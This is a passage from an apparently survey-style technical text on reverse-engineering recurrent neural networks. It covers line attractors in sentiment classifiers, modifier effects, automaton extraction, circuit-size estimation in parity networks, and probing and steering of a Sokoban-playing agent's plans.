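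$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,\big(\ell_a^\top J_{\text{in}}\, x\big)$$

### A line through the state space

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied this analysis to networks that classify a text as positive or negative. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and a single-gate relative of the GRU on each of three datasets: 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They analysed the best network for each combination of network type and dataset, and their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp.

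Plots of the trained network's individual units looked impossible to interpret, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its state. An untrained LSTM's state varied along many more. The trained network's state started near the middle of the space formed by these few directions. Words such as "amazing" moved it towards one end, words such as "horrible" towards the other, and neutral words had little effect.

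When the network started from a state taken from a real review and received no further input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. Minimising $q$ from many starting states gave about 500 approximate fixed points. They lay along a slightly curved line whose main direction matched the output layer's weights, so the state's position on the line determines the network's answer.

The eigenvalues show how long the network keeps that position. At a typical fixed point, the slowest direction had a memory time of roughly 1,000 words and the next two had memory times of roughly 100, while changes in most other directions faded quickly. Based on the table above, a word at the start of an average review would still have about 84% of its effect at the end.

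The projection of a word's input onto the left eigenvector, $\ell_1^\top J_{\text{in}}\,x$, had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was close to zero for neutral words. The corresponding right eigenvector pointed along the line. Each positive or negative word therefore pushes the state to a neighbouring fixed point, where it stays until the next such word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the network simply counts positive and negative words.

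The same arrangement appeared in almost all combinations of network and dataset. One exception was the simple recurrent network trained on Yelp, whose state had an unstable oscillation.

Networks trained on other classification tasks can have different arrangements of fixed points. Earlier work had suggested that a network sorting text into $N$ classes learns a surface of fixed points with $N-1$ dimensions, one for each quantity it has to track. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained networks to sort voice commands into seven kinds of request, such as finding a film. They found a few separate attractors and saddles rather than a six-dimensional surface, and the number of these points depended on the type and size of the network. Perhaps accumulating evidence gradually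 is less useful when commands are short.

### How well the linear account predicts the network

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the linear approximation by finding the fixed point nearest each state in a review and using the linear formula there to predict the next state. The prediction was off by about 10% of the length of the state vector. Predicting no change at all might do nearly as well on many words, because a neutral word hardly moves the state. They do not report that baseline.

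Over many steps the errors accumulated and the predicted path diverged from the real one. The linearised LSTM also classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so a linear rule can classify most reviews correctly, but linearising this network does not produce one accurate enough to replace it.

Part of the difficulty is that the fixed points describe a network without input, while a real review supplies a new word at every step. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) starts with fixed points under constant input and leaves the effect of changing input to a later stage of analysis. When the input changes, the fixed point can move. In the image classifier studied in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), the state follows a moving fixed point about one step behind. One can also linearise along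 the path the state takes, as later work on flip-flop networks does, or look for fixed points in transformers that repeat their layers.

Counting words cannot explain everything the networks do, because it ignores word order. A bag-of-words model, which adds up a separate weight for each word, scored 93.4% on Yelp, while the LSTM scored 95.1% and the GRU 95.8%. This gap suggested that the better networks were also using phrases such as "not bad". On the IMDB reviews, however, the bag-of-words model beat all four networks.

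### How "not" changes the next word

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) confirmed this on a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about four percentage points, to near that of a bag-of-words model.

To see how a network might handle modifiers such as "extremely" and "not", the researchers first trained one on an artificial language. Its words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the values of the next four. The network had to keep a running total of these values. It learned a line attractor, but the two modifiers pushed its state off the line instead of along it, for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not". During those steps, the network responded differently to the words it read.

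Words in a real vocabulary aren't labeled as modifiers, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed $J_{\text{in}}$, the network's sensitivity to its next input. Words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning".

Each of these words moved the state to a different place off the line. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation among these places. In the plane formed by those directions, "not" and "never" were on one side and "extremely" and "very" were on the other. The average memory times were 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. The paper says at one point that the effects last for tens of words, but that seems too long, since only about 10% of a change in the slower direction remains after ten words.

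A short formula describes how the displacement changes the network's response:

$$J_{\text{in}}(h) \approx J_{\text{in}}(h^*) + \sum_{p} \big((h - h^*)^\top m_p\big)\, A_p$$

Each $m_p$ is a direction off the line, and the matrix $A_p$ describes how a displacement in that direction changes the response to every next word. Suppose "good" normally raises the output by 1, and "not" creates a displacement that changes this effect by −2. "Not good" then lowers the output by 1. If the displacement is in the slower direction, about half of it remains three words later, so "good" has no effect (1 − 1 = 0). With three directions, the formula captured 98% of the variation in the real network's response across modifier words.

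Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested these directions by removing, at every step, the part of the state that lay in a three-dimensional space of modifier directions. "Not" and "extremely" lost their effects, while the network still added up positive and negative words. Accuracy on the test reviews fell about as much as it did after shuffling. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect, but this is a rather weak control because the state may vary very little along random directions. The stronger evidence is that the damage was limited to modifiers.

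The GRU's learned initial state lay well off the line, where it acted like "extremely" and gave the opening words of a review more weight. Moving the initial state out of the modifier plane lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points. Words at the end of a review also counted for more, because a word's immediate effect on the output was larger than its lasting effect and took about 50 words to settle. Adding 50 blank tokens to each review removed this extra weight and lowered accuracy by 0.05 points.

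As a further check, they added 400 modifier words with fading effects to a bag-of-words model and gave extra weight to the start and end of each review. This raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.6% to 95.6%, closing about 90% of the gap with the GRU. These effects are therefore enough to explain most of the GRU's advantage, though similar accuracy alone does not show that the GRU works this way. On IMDB, the extended model was more accurate than the GRU.

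Only gated networks learned to handle modifiers. The simple recurrent network had no clear modifier directions and gave "awesome" almost the same value with or without "not". Simple recurrent networks could in theory use the same mechanism, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that these networks are harder to train.

### What a sentiment probe would have found

Neither study trained a probe on these networks, but their results imply that a linear probe trained to predict whether a review is positive would recover roughly the direction of the line of fixed points, with accuracy close to the network's own. This is because the output layer computes a linear function of the last state, and its weights point in nearly the same direction as the line. If applied during a review, the probe would probably show the evidence building up.

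However, the probe would not show how the network holds its position on the line, just as a probe for the running sum could not reveal the self-connection that preserved it. In the example with units $a$ and $b$, lowering the self-connection of $a$ from 1 to 0.99 would hardly change a probe's output over a few steps, but the memory would fade over about 100 steps instead of lasting permanently.

A probe can read the sentiment correctly at every step of a review even if the early words no longer have much effect on the network's state. Positive reviews tend to contain positive words throughout, so new words can keep the state positive. Suppose every word adds 1 to a unit with a self-connection of 0.9. The unit's value rises towards 10 and stays there, although its memory time is only 9.5 words. To measure how long the memory lasts, one has to follow the effect of a single word through neutral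 text or calculate the eigenvalues.

The effect of "not" would be even easier to miss. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo defined the modifier directions to be at right angles to the line, so a probe that reads only the position on the line cannot detect a displacement in those directions. It would show the output falling after "not good" but wouldn't explain the fall. Examining the two directions in which the state varies most wouldn't help either, because the modifier displacements lay outside them.

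A separate probe could probably detect whether "not" had appeared in the last few words. But someone would first have to think of testing for it, and success might show only that the word had left a trace. The change in $J_{\text{in}}$ shows that the trace affects how the network processes the next word.

### Which units and weights

The dynamical analysis reveals less about the parts of the network than Lakretz and colleagues' analysis of the agreement LSTM, which identified the units that stored number and the connections that controlled their gates. An eigenvector generally has a nonzero value for every unit, and neither sentiment study identifies which units or recurrent connections produce the slow direction.

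Leaving out these details can be useful. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. A fixed-point description can therefore apply to many networks, while a circuit found in one network may not exist in another.

Networks trained to add up evidence usually learn line attractors, but not always. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks that do such a task without the directions of barely decaying activity that a line attractor requires. One therefore has to analyse the network itself, not just its task, before concluding that it contains a line attractor.

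The 2019 study also included no intervention. Its Jacobians come from the network's own equations, so they show what a very small change would do at the next step, which a probe cannot show. They do not reliably predict the effect of a larger change over a whole review, because the approximation errors accumulate. A direct test would move the state along the line mid-review, let the network read the rest, and check whether the final output shifts by the expected amount. The 2020 study did intervene, but on directions that may involve many units, so it confirmed the role of those directions without identifying a circuit.

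### From orbits to "kick" neurons

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, analyzed the networks' dynamics first, then their units and weights. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on its current state. Their simplest case has two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state almost always emits symbol 1, and the other symbol 3.

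Simple recurrent networks were trained to produce sequences with the same statistics, with only random noise as input. Instead of tanh, they used ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The main analyses use networks with 150 units.

Without noise, the network's state always settled at the same fixed point. With noise, it followed a closed orbit, moving slowly through two regions and quickly between them. The orbit grew as the noise became stronger. This differs from the arrangement one might expect, in which each hidden state has its own stable fixed point and noise occasionally pushes the network from one to the other.

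Linearising around the fixed point explained little here, because noise sustains the movement. Torre and colleagues instead ran short simulations from many places on the orbit and counted the steps until the most likely symbol changed. In the slow regions this took more than eight steps, and different noise sent the state along different paths. The state then reached a "kick zone", where small changes could grow and push it out. Beyond the kick zone, the state moved to the other slow region along nearly the same path regardless of the noise.

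Two groups of three units stood out in the two-state network. Before ReLU, each group's activity was strongly negative in one slow region, close to zero in the kick zone, and positive during the move to the other region. When a unit's activity is near zero, a little noise can determine whether it switches on, so Torre and colleagues called these units kick neurons.

The noise reaches the kick neurons through recurrent connections from two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, that accumulate it over time. Each population excites itself and one group of kick neurons, and inhibits the other population and the other group. The kick neurons within a group also excite one another. Once noise has pushed a group's activity past zero, these connections reinforce that activity and drive the state into the other slow region.

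Torre and colleagues then tested this circuit by starting runs from the same states with the same noise and comparing what happened over 60 steps. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the state in its current slow region, as did removing the noise that reached them through the accumulating populations. Doubling either one made the state overshoot the other region. The same changes to neurons outside those populations left the switching intact.

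A probe could easily have identified which slow region the network was in, because the two regions produce different symbols. A researcher might then have concluded that the network stores two stable states, although neither persists without noise. The probe would probably not have singled out the kick neurons, because the much larger accumulating populations also differ between the two regions.

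The circuit does not seem to be an accident of one training run. Similar weight patterns appeared in networks trained on chains of three, four and five hidden states, and in a network trained on three fully connected states, where several copies of the circuit worked together. However, the reported silencing and doubling tests were on the two-state network.

It is also less clear how closely the network's timing matches that of the original process. The two-state model is equally likely to switch at every step, no matter how long it has been in a state, whereas Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as nearly periodic. Their comparison of successive symbols could miss this difference. Comparing how long the model and the network stay in each state would test for it directly.

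## Parity and flip-flop networks: several circuits for one behaviour

Torre and colleagues found similar circuits in several networks, each trained to imitate a different hidden Markov model. The ideal way to find out whether networks with the same behaviour generally share a circuit would be to train many networks on one task and test every group of units in each. This is feasible only if the networks and the task are very small.

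Computing parity is such a task. The network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs, after each symbol, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For the string 1101, the outputs are odd, even, even, odd. The network has to store one bit, which each 1 flips and each 0 leaves unchanged.

A deterministic finite automaton with two states can do the same. Such an automaton has a fixed list of states, a start state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input symbol. It accepts a string if reading the string leaves it in a state marked as accepting. For parity, the states are "even" and "odd", and a 1 switches the state while a 0 leaves it unchanged.

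A search for fixed points, like the one on the sentiment networks, can miss even this simple memory. With the input held at 1, a parity network has to alternate between two states, and neither is a fixed point.

### Turning a network into an automaton

A hidden state is a list of real numbers, so it could in principle take endlessly many values. In a well-trained network, however, the values tend to form clusters. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, treated these clusters as the states of an automaton. Their networks multiply the previous state by the input:

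$$h_{t,i} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, h_{t-1,j}\, x_{t,k}\Big)$$

Only one entry of $x_t$ is 1 at each step, so every symbol has its own matrix of recurrent weights. This suits an automaton, in which every symbol has its own set of transitions.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the extraction in detail:

1. Divide each unit's range, from 0 to 1, into $q$ equal intervals. With $N$ units this gives $q^N$ boxes.
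2. Make the box that contains the network's initial state the start state of the automaton.
3. Feed the network each possible symbol from there and note which box it lands in. A new box becomes a new state of the automaton, while a box already visited only adds a transition.
4. Repeat this from every new box, using the hidden state that reached it first, until no new boxes appear.
5. Merge any automaton states that give the same answers for every possible continuation.

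In their worked example, a network with two units and $q = 3$ has nine boxes, and the search visits only six. The resulting automaton accepts every string without three 0s in a row.

The extracted automaton depends on $q$. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks with eight units on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton. By varying $q$, they often extracted several automata from one network, all of which classified the training strings correctly. They recommend choosing the smallest, because it usually did best on new strings. On strings of 1,000 symbols, the smallest automata were wrong 0.02% of the time and the others 4.41%.

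The networks themselves were wrong 4.59% of the time on those strings. Omlin and Giles were looking for the rule behind the data, so they could count an automaton that outperformed its network as a success. But the automaton is a poor description of the network on long strings because it leaves out the network's errors, which Omlin and Giles attribute to hidden states that become less stable as the string gets longer.

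### Using the network as a teacher

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of units, so a 50-unit network has $2^{50}$ boxes even with only two intervals per unit. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this on networks with 50 or more units. The search did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the incomplete automata often had more than 60,000 states.

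Their own method uses L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether given strings should be accepted and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a string on which it fails.

Running the trained network on a string is enough to answer a question about that string. To check a whole automaton, Weiss and colleagues compare it with a rough division of the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region. Suppose two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. The automaton must classify the two strings differently once some continuation is added, so the method adds that continuation to both and runs them through the network. If the network's classification differs from the automaton's for either extended string, L\*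 has a counterexample and revises the automaton. If both classifications match, the region was too coarse and the method splits it. For parity, the strings "0" and "1" start in the same region, but the network classifies them as even and odd, so the method splits the region.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs trained on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages. One of these languages consists of all strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The method recovered the correct automaton for each language in under two seconds. It also recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of 54 GRUs and LSTMs trained on random languages.

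The method also finds mistakes that ordinary testing misses. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but the extraction showed within a few seconds that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

Some languages need more memory than any finite automaton has. Checking that brackets balance at any depth, for example, requires a counter with no upper limit. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from a GRU trained on balanced brackets, each counterexample led L\* to add one more level of nesting to its automaton, up to eight levels. Even when the automaton and the regions agree, the network may still behave differently on some strings.

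### What the automaton leaves open

An extracted automaton groups two hidden states together if the network would give the same outputs after both, whatever inputs followed. Its transitions come from running the network, so they describe how one state leads to another, which a probe trained on separate states does not show.

The automaton does not identify the units that hold the information, though. Weiss and colleagues see an advantage in assuming nothing about the inside of the network, because their method then works on any architecture. But it also means that two networks with different circuits can yield the same automaton.

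Two different networks can compute parity with two units that are each either on or off. In the "switch" network, the first unit is on after an odd number of 1s, and the second unit is always off. In the "cycle" network, each 1 moves the two units one step through the repeating sequence 00, 01, 11, 10. The cycle network answers "odd" if exactly one unit is on.

Extraction initially finds two states in the switch network and four in the cycle network. After merging, both have the same two-state automaton. Yet copying the first unit from another run always transfers the parity in the switch network, while copying one unit in the cycle network gives the right answer only half the time. A linear probe for parity classifies every state of the switch network correctly, but at most three of the cycle network's four.

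Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between automaton extraction and the recent discovery of circuits in large language models. Both methods explicitly describe a network's inner workings, but only circuit discovery identifies the components involved.

### Patching every subset of units

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the components in 30 independently trained GRUs. Each GRU has only six hidden units, reads strings of six symbols and outputs the parity after each symbol. All 30 networks classify all 64 possible strings correctly.

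To find the units that carry the parity, He and colleagues combined the states of two runs:

1. They chose three short strings of three symbols each: a base, a donor and a suffix.
2. The network read the base and the donor separately, and they recorded the six hidden units after each.
3. They built a new state that took a chosen set of units from the donor run and the other units from the base run.
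4. The network continued from this mixed state and read the suffix.
5. They counted a success if the final answer was the parity of the donor followed by the suffix.

Suppose the base is 100, the donor 110 and the suffix 010. The base and the suffix together contain two 1s, so without patching the network outputs "even". If the copied units carry the parity, patching should change the output to "odd", because the donor and the suffix together contain three 1s.

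He and colleagues calculated the success rate of all 64 subsets of the six units, including the empty one, over all 512 combinations of base, donor and suffix. The agreement LSTM had far too many subsets of units to test them all.

With $\mu_S$ for the success rate of a set $S$, the circuit size at a threshold $\tau$ is the size of the smallest set that exceeds it:

$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\}$$

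At a threshold of 0.9, the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Copying nothing succeeds about half the time, because the base and the donor have the same parity in half the combinations. If a patch does no harm in those cases, it needs to work in only 80% of the others to reach a success rate of 0.9.

Probing the whole state would not have revealed any of the differences in circuit size, because every network's linear output layer decodes parity perfectly from that state.

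The differences may also depend on treating units as the components. Parity is a single bit, and some networks may encode it along one direction that involves three units. A search for directions, like the one on the copying networks, could then find a one-dimensional subspace in networks whose circuit sizes differ. He and colleagues note that their statistical method would also work for learned subspaces, but in the parity networks they tested only sets of units.

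### Why the threshold matters

He and colleagues also examined versions of the networks saved every 100 steps during training. In ten networks, the circuit size changed while accuracy stayed at or near 100%. In one of them, the circuit shrank from four units to three between steps 100 and 200. That network already classified 63 of the 64 strings correctly at step 100.

A change in circuit size may reflect only a slight change in mechanism. For example, the circuit size falls from four to three if the success rate of the best three-unit set rises from 0.899 to 0.901, crossing the threshold. These crossings were located by interpolating between the weights of successive saved versions of a network, so the network may never have had the exact weights at which a crossing was found.

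The threshold can also make two networks look more alike or more different than they are. In one study, He and colleagues tested copies of the language model GPT-2 small that differed only in random seed. In one copy, the best pair of attention heads (the components that move information between positions) had a success rate of 0.905, and the best set of three had 0.990. Its circuit size is therefore two at a threshold of 0.9 but three at 0.95. In another copy, the best pair reached 0.975, so its circuit size is two at both thresholds.

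For the parity networks, the counts of ten, nineteen and one don't show how close each network was to the next set size up or down. Reporting the best success rate for each set size would show this.

One network can also have several circuits that pass the test. In a network on the path between two saved versions of a parity network, He and colleagues found three different sets of at most three units with success rates above 0.9 (0.940, 0.932 and 0.902). It would therefore be misleading to speak of "the circuit" for parity in that network.

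### The cost of a claim about a circuit

In most networks nobody can test every subset on every input, so researchers estimate success rates from a sample of interventions. He and colleagues worked out how large the sample must be to support a claim such as "some set of at most three units has a success rate above 0.9".

Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable probability of asserting the claim if it is false. Any procedure that respects this limit, and is certain to assert the claim eventually if it is true, needs on average at least this many interventions:

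$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

$D^*$ is the average amount of evidence that one intervention provides against the most similar network for which the claim is false, assuming the best choice of interventions. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the data must favour the true network over that alternative by about 20 to 1. Evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, and $\ln 20$ is about 3, so if each intervention contributes 0.01, the experiment needs about 300 interventions.

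For a claim about circuit size, $D^*$ depends on the threshold $\tau$ and the success rate $p$ of the best set:

$$D^* = p \ln\frac{p}{\tau} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}$$

With $p = 0.94$ and $\tau = 0.9$, this is almost exactly 0.01. He and colleagues simulated such tests on one parity network, using its known success rates. The table shows the results for a threshold of 0.9 and $\alpha = 0.05$:

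| Success rate of the best set | Lower bound on interventions | Median needed in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 293 | 1,280 |
| 0.92 | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 0.91 | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.905 | 21,200 | 83,700 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the work required, so a claim about a set that only just passes takes a great deal of work to establish, even in a network with six units.

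The simulated procedure needed four to five times the minimum number of interventions in these cases. It averages the evidence for the 42 sets of at most three units, since the claim requires only one set to pass. Multiplying the evidence instead requires learning about all 42 sets, and it took 4.5 to 16 times as many interventions.

Researchers more often test each candidate set on a fixed sample and check whether any score exceeds the threshold. This can lead to frequent false claims, because the highest of 42 noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate. When the best set was actually 0.01 below the threshold, this method falsely claimed that a set exceeded it in 52% of cases with 100 tests per set, and in 16% with 1,000. The averaging procedure never made this false claim in 2,000 simulated tests. In the least favourable case, with all 42 sets exactly at the threshold, it made a false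 claim 1.4% of the time, below the 5% allowed.

Showing that no smaller set of components would suffice takes far more interventions than showing that a given set does. A single working set of three proves that three components are enough, but proving that two are not enough requires ruling out every pair. In a language model with 336 attention heads, He and colleagues needed 100 interventions to establish that three heads could carry the answer to a factual question, and 114,148 to rule out all the pairs. Many studies that report a "smallest" circuit have probably established only that it suffices.

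### Circuits that change over time

He and colleagues patched the parity networks only after the third symbol, so their results show where the networks represented parity at that moment. A network could use some units to hold a value and others to change it. *Time-resolved circuit discovery* looks for such differences by combining ablations with Jacobians.

The ablations last only for a chosen window of steps. Suppose a network has a memory unit and a gating unit that lets new input reach the memory. Silencing the gating unit prevents the memory from changing when a new value arrives, but does no harm the rest of the time. Averaging the effect over a long sequence could make the gating unit look unimportant because it matters at only a few steps.

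The Jacobians measure how strongly the units affect one another at each step. In a simple recurrent network, a connection with a weight of 0.8 has an effect of 0.8 when the receiving unit is at 0, but about 0.08 when that unit is at 0.95. So the effective connections change from step to step even though the weights stay the same.

Calculating the Jacobian at the states the network visits also avoids having to choose a nearby fixed point. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, list this choice and the errors that build up over many steps as difficulties with fixed-point analysis. To address these, they train the network together with a second model, which switches between linear approximations, and a function that learns to find the network's fixed points. Their method changes how the network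 is trained, whereas Jacobians can be calculated along the path of an existing network.

*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (2025) introduced the combined method and tested it on two tasks with known mechanisms. In the first, the network was a ring attractor, in which a bump of activity on a ring of units represents a position. The method recovered the circuits that kept the bump still, moved it gradually and made it jump. In the second, a network had to infer the hidden state of a Markov model, and that state could be decoded from the circuits as well as from the full network. The second result is weaker evidence of a mechanism, because a state can be decoded from units that do not compute it.

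The researchers then studied networks trained on a context-dependent flip-flop task. A flip-flop is a memory that holds its value until a signal changes it. Parity is a simple example, in which every 1 reverses the value. Here the network must also take account of a changing context. Each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, so it could only increase or only decrease the activity of the units it connected to, as is roughly true of biological neurons.

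They found distinct circuits for holding the memory, switching it and responding to the context. The memory circuit consisted mainly of excitatory units that reinforce one another, while the switching circuit used inhibitory units when the memory switched. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed stable and a separate gating circuit reorganised its effective connections.

An analysis that averages over time would not show that some units store the value while others control access to it. An extracted automaton would not show this either, although it could show that a new context changes the effect of a pulse. The agreement LSTM has a similar separation between its number units and the unit that helps control their gates.

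A later version of the work, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (2026), is listed for the International Conference on Machine Learning. It reports that the method recovered known circuits with high precision and was more robust than selecting units by correlation. This advantage is plausible, because correlated units need not control the behaviour. In one of the counting LSTMs, for example, two units followed the count but did not control the behaviour.

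The later version also applies the method to networks trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset, which contains recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The networks' connections follow known anatomy, and one group of units is modelled on VIP cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. In the analysis, these units helped process unexpected images, but only at particular moments. The timing of their activity also appears to drive the network's prediction errors, which signal a difference between an input and the network's prediction. The interventions were on the artificial network, so testing whether timing has the same effect in mice would require experiments on real VIP cells.

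## A Sokoban agent: from probed plans to the weights that build them

Most of the networks described so far had to store something small, such as one bit, a count, or whether a noun was singular or plural. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban may have to store a whole sequence of moves before making them. Three studies, with some authors in common, have looked for such plans. The first two relied mainly on probes, and the third examined the network's weights.

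In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 × 8 squares.

### A state laid out like the board

The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, an architecture that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A DRC layer has 32 channels in place of an ordinary LSTM layer's list of units, and each channel has one value for every square of the board. One channel connects to another through a kernel, which is a 3 × 3 grid of weights, instead of the single weight that connects two units. The kernel computes a square's new value from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights at every square.

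The network has three such layers and runs them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. In layer $d$ at tick $n$, the candidate for the cell state is

$$\tilde c_d^{\,n} = \tanh\big(W_e * e + W_1 * h_{d-1}^{\,n} + W_2 * h_d^{\,n-1} + b\big)$$

where $*$ applies a kernel at every square. The three inputs are an encoding $e$ of the current board, the hidden state of the layer below, and the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick. (The lowest layer has none below it and uses the top layer's state from the previous tick.) The gates have the same form, and the rest of the update is that of an ordinary LSTM, except that the output gate uses tanh and can therefore be negative. After the third tick, a small network without recurrence reads the top layer and chooses to move up, down, left or right.

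A kernel can carry information about a distant wall only one square at a time. The only other route is a shortcut that passes on each channel's average and maximum over the board.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC with 1.29 million parameters for two billion steps on 900,000 levels. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error from a reward. The network gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. They gave it no planning procedure and no model of the game's rules.

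### Time to think

The trained network solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels. If it first receives the opening board six extra times without being allowed to move, it solves 81.3%. On hard levels, the same thinking time raises the solve rate from 42.8% to 49.7%. The additional levels it solves tend to need longer solutions. Without thinking time, the network puts its first box on a target about four steps too early in these levels, which suggests that it pushes boxes before it has computed the consequences.

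The network also seems to make thinking time for itself. At the start of some levels, the agent (the player's figure, which the network controls) walks in a loop and returns to the same square without touching a box. Every step costs 0.1 points, so training should discourage this unless it has some benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues call it pacing and tested whether the benefit is time:

- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the loops that began in the first five steps.
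- When they replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they retrained the network with a waiting move that cost less than walking, it waited more, while the total number of steps spent looping or waiting stayed about the same.

This is convincing evidence that the network benefits from the extra computation, but weaker evidence that it plans, because a network that slowly applies many rules of thumb could also benefit from more time.

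### Probing each square for a future move

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in a separately trained DRC of the same design. They defined two properties for each square: the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either can also be "never". Both properties depend on the agent's later behaviour, so the researchers can only fill in their values after the level is over.

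Each probe was linear and predicted what would happen at a square from just the 32 cell-state values at that square in one layer, so with five possible answers it had only 160 weights. "Never" is the right answer for most squares, which makes plain accuracy misleading. Bush and colleagues therefore used F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. In the second layer, the scores were between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four push directions and about 0.82 for the agent's four directions. Probes given the same square of the raw board instead of the cell state scored between 0 and 0.31.

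That baseline is weak because one square of the raw board contains no information about its surroundings. As with ELMo, an untrained copy of the network would be a fairer comparison. Bush and colleagues did probe versions of the network saved during training, and the scores rose mostly early on. This helps, but the probes had to predict the agent's behaviour, which was also changing during training.

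Drawn on the board as arrows, the probe's outputs usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over five thinking steps, which give the network 15 extra ticks, the arrows came to predict what the agent later did more accurately. In many examples, several routes grew at once, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Some routes first ran through a passage where the agent could not get behind the box to push it, then switched to a longer path. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network runs something like a bidirectional search, in which a route grows from both ends until they meet.

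These examples were chosen by eye, but one experiment tested the idea quantitatively. In a set of handmade levels, the tempting first move pushes a box onto a target at the mouth of a corridor and cuts off another box at the far end. If a path has to grow back from the far end before the network can avoid this mistake, the network should need more thinking steps for longer corridors, and it did. It solved at least half of the levels with no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three steps to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long.

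Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes in 2024, but gave them the hidden and cell states of all three layers and tested them on hard levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 0.864, and it predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. The probe for agent directions scored 0.723.

### Steering the agent with probe weights

Both groups then used their probes to intervene, as others had done with the agreement LSTM. Bush and colleagues added a probe's weight vector for the desired answer to the cell state at a square:

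$$\tilde c = c + w$$

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, it took the shorter option. On every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and they added the appropriate direction at the start of the long one until the agent had followed it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from probes with random weights, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

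| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between probes. Perhaps almost any large disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. A further experiment, on levels with a corridor that the agent normally blocks, is harder to explain as disruption. Adding the right directions let the agent solve levels that it had always failed without thinking time.

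All these levels were handmade and fairly simple. Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on ordinary hard levels, at single steps, and used the smallest change that raises the probe's score for a direction to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$\tilde h = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - w \cdot h)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

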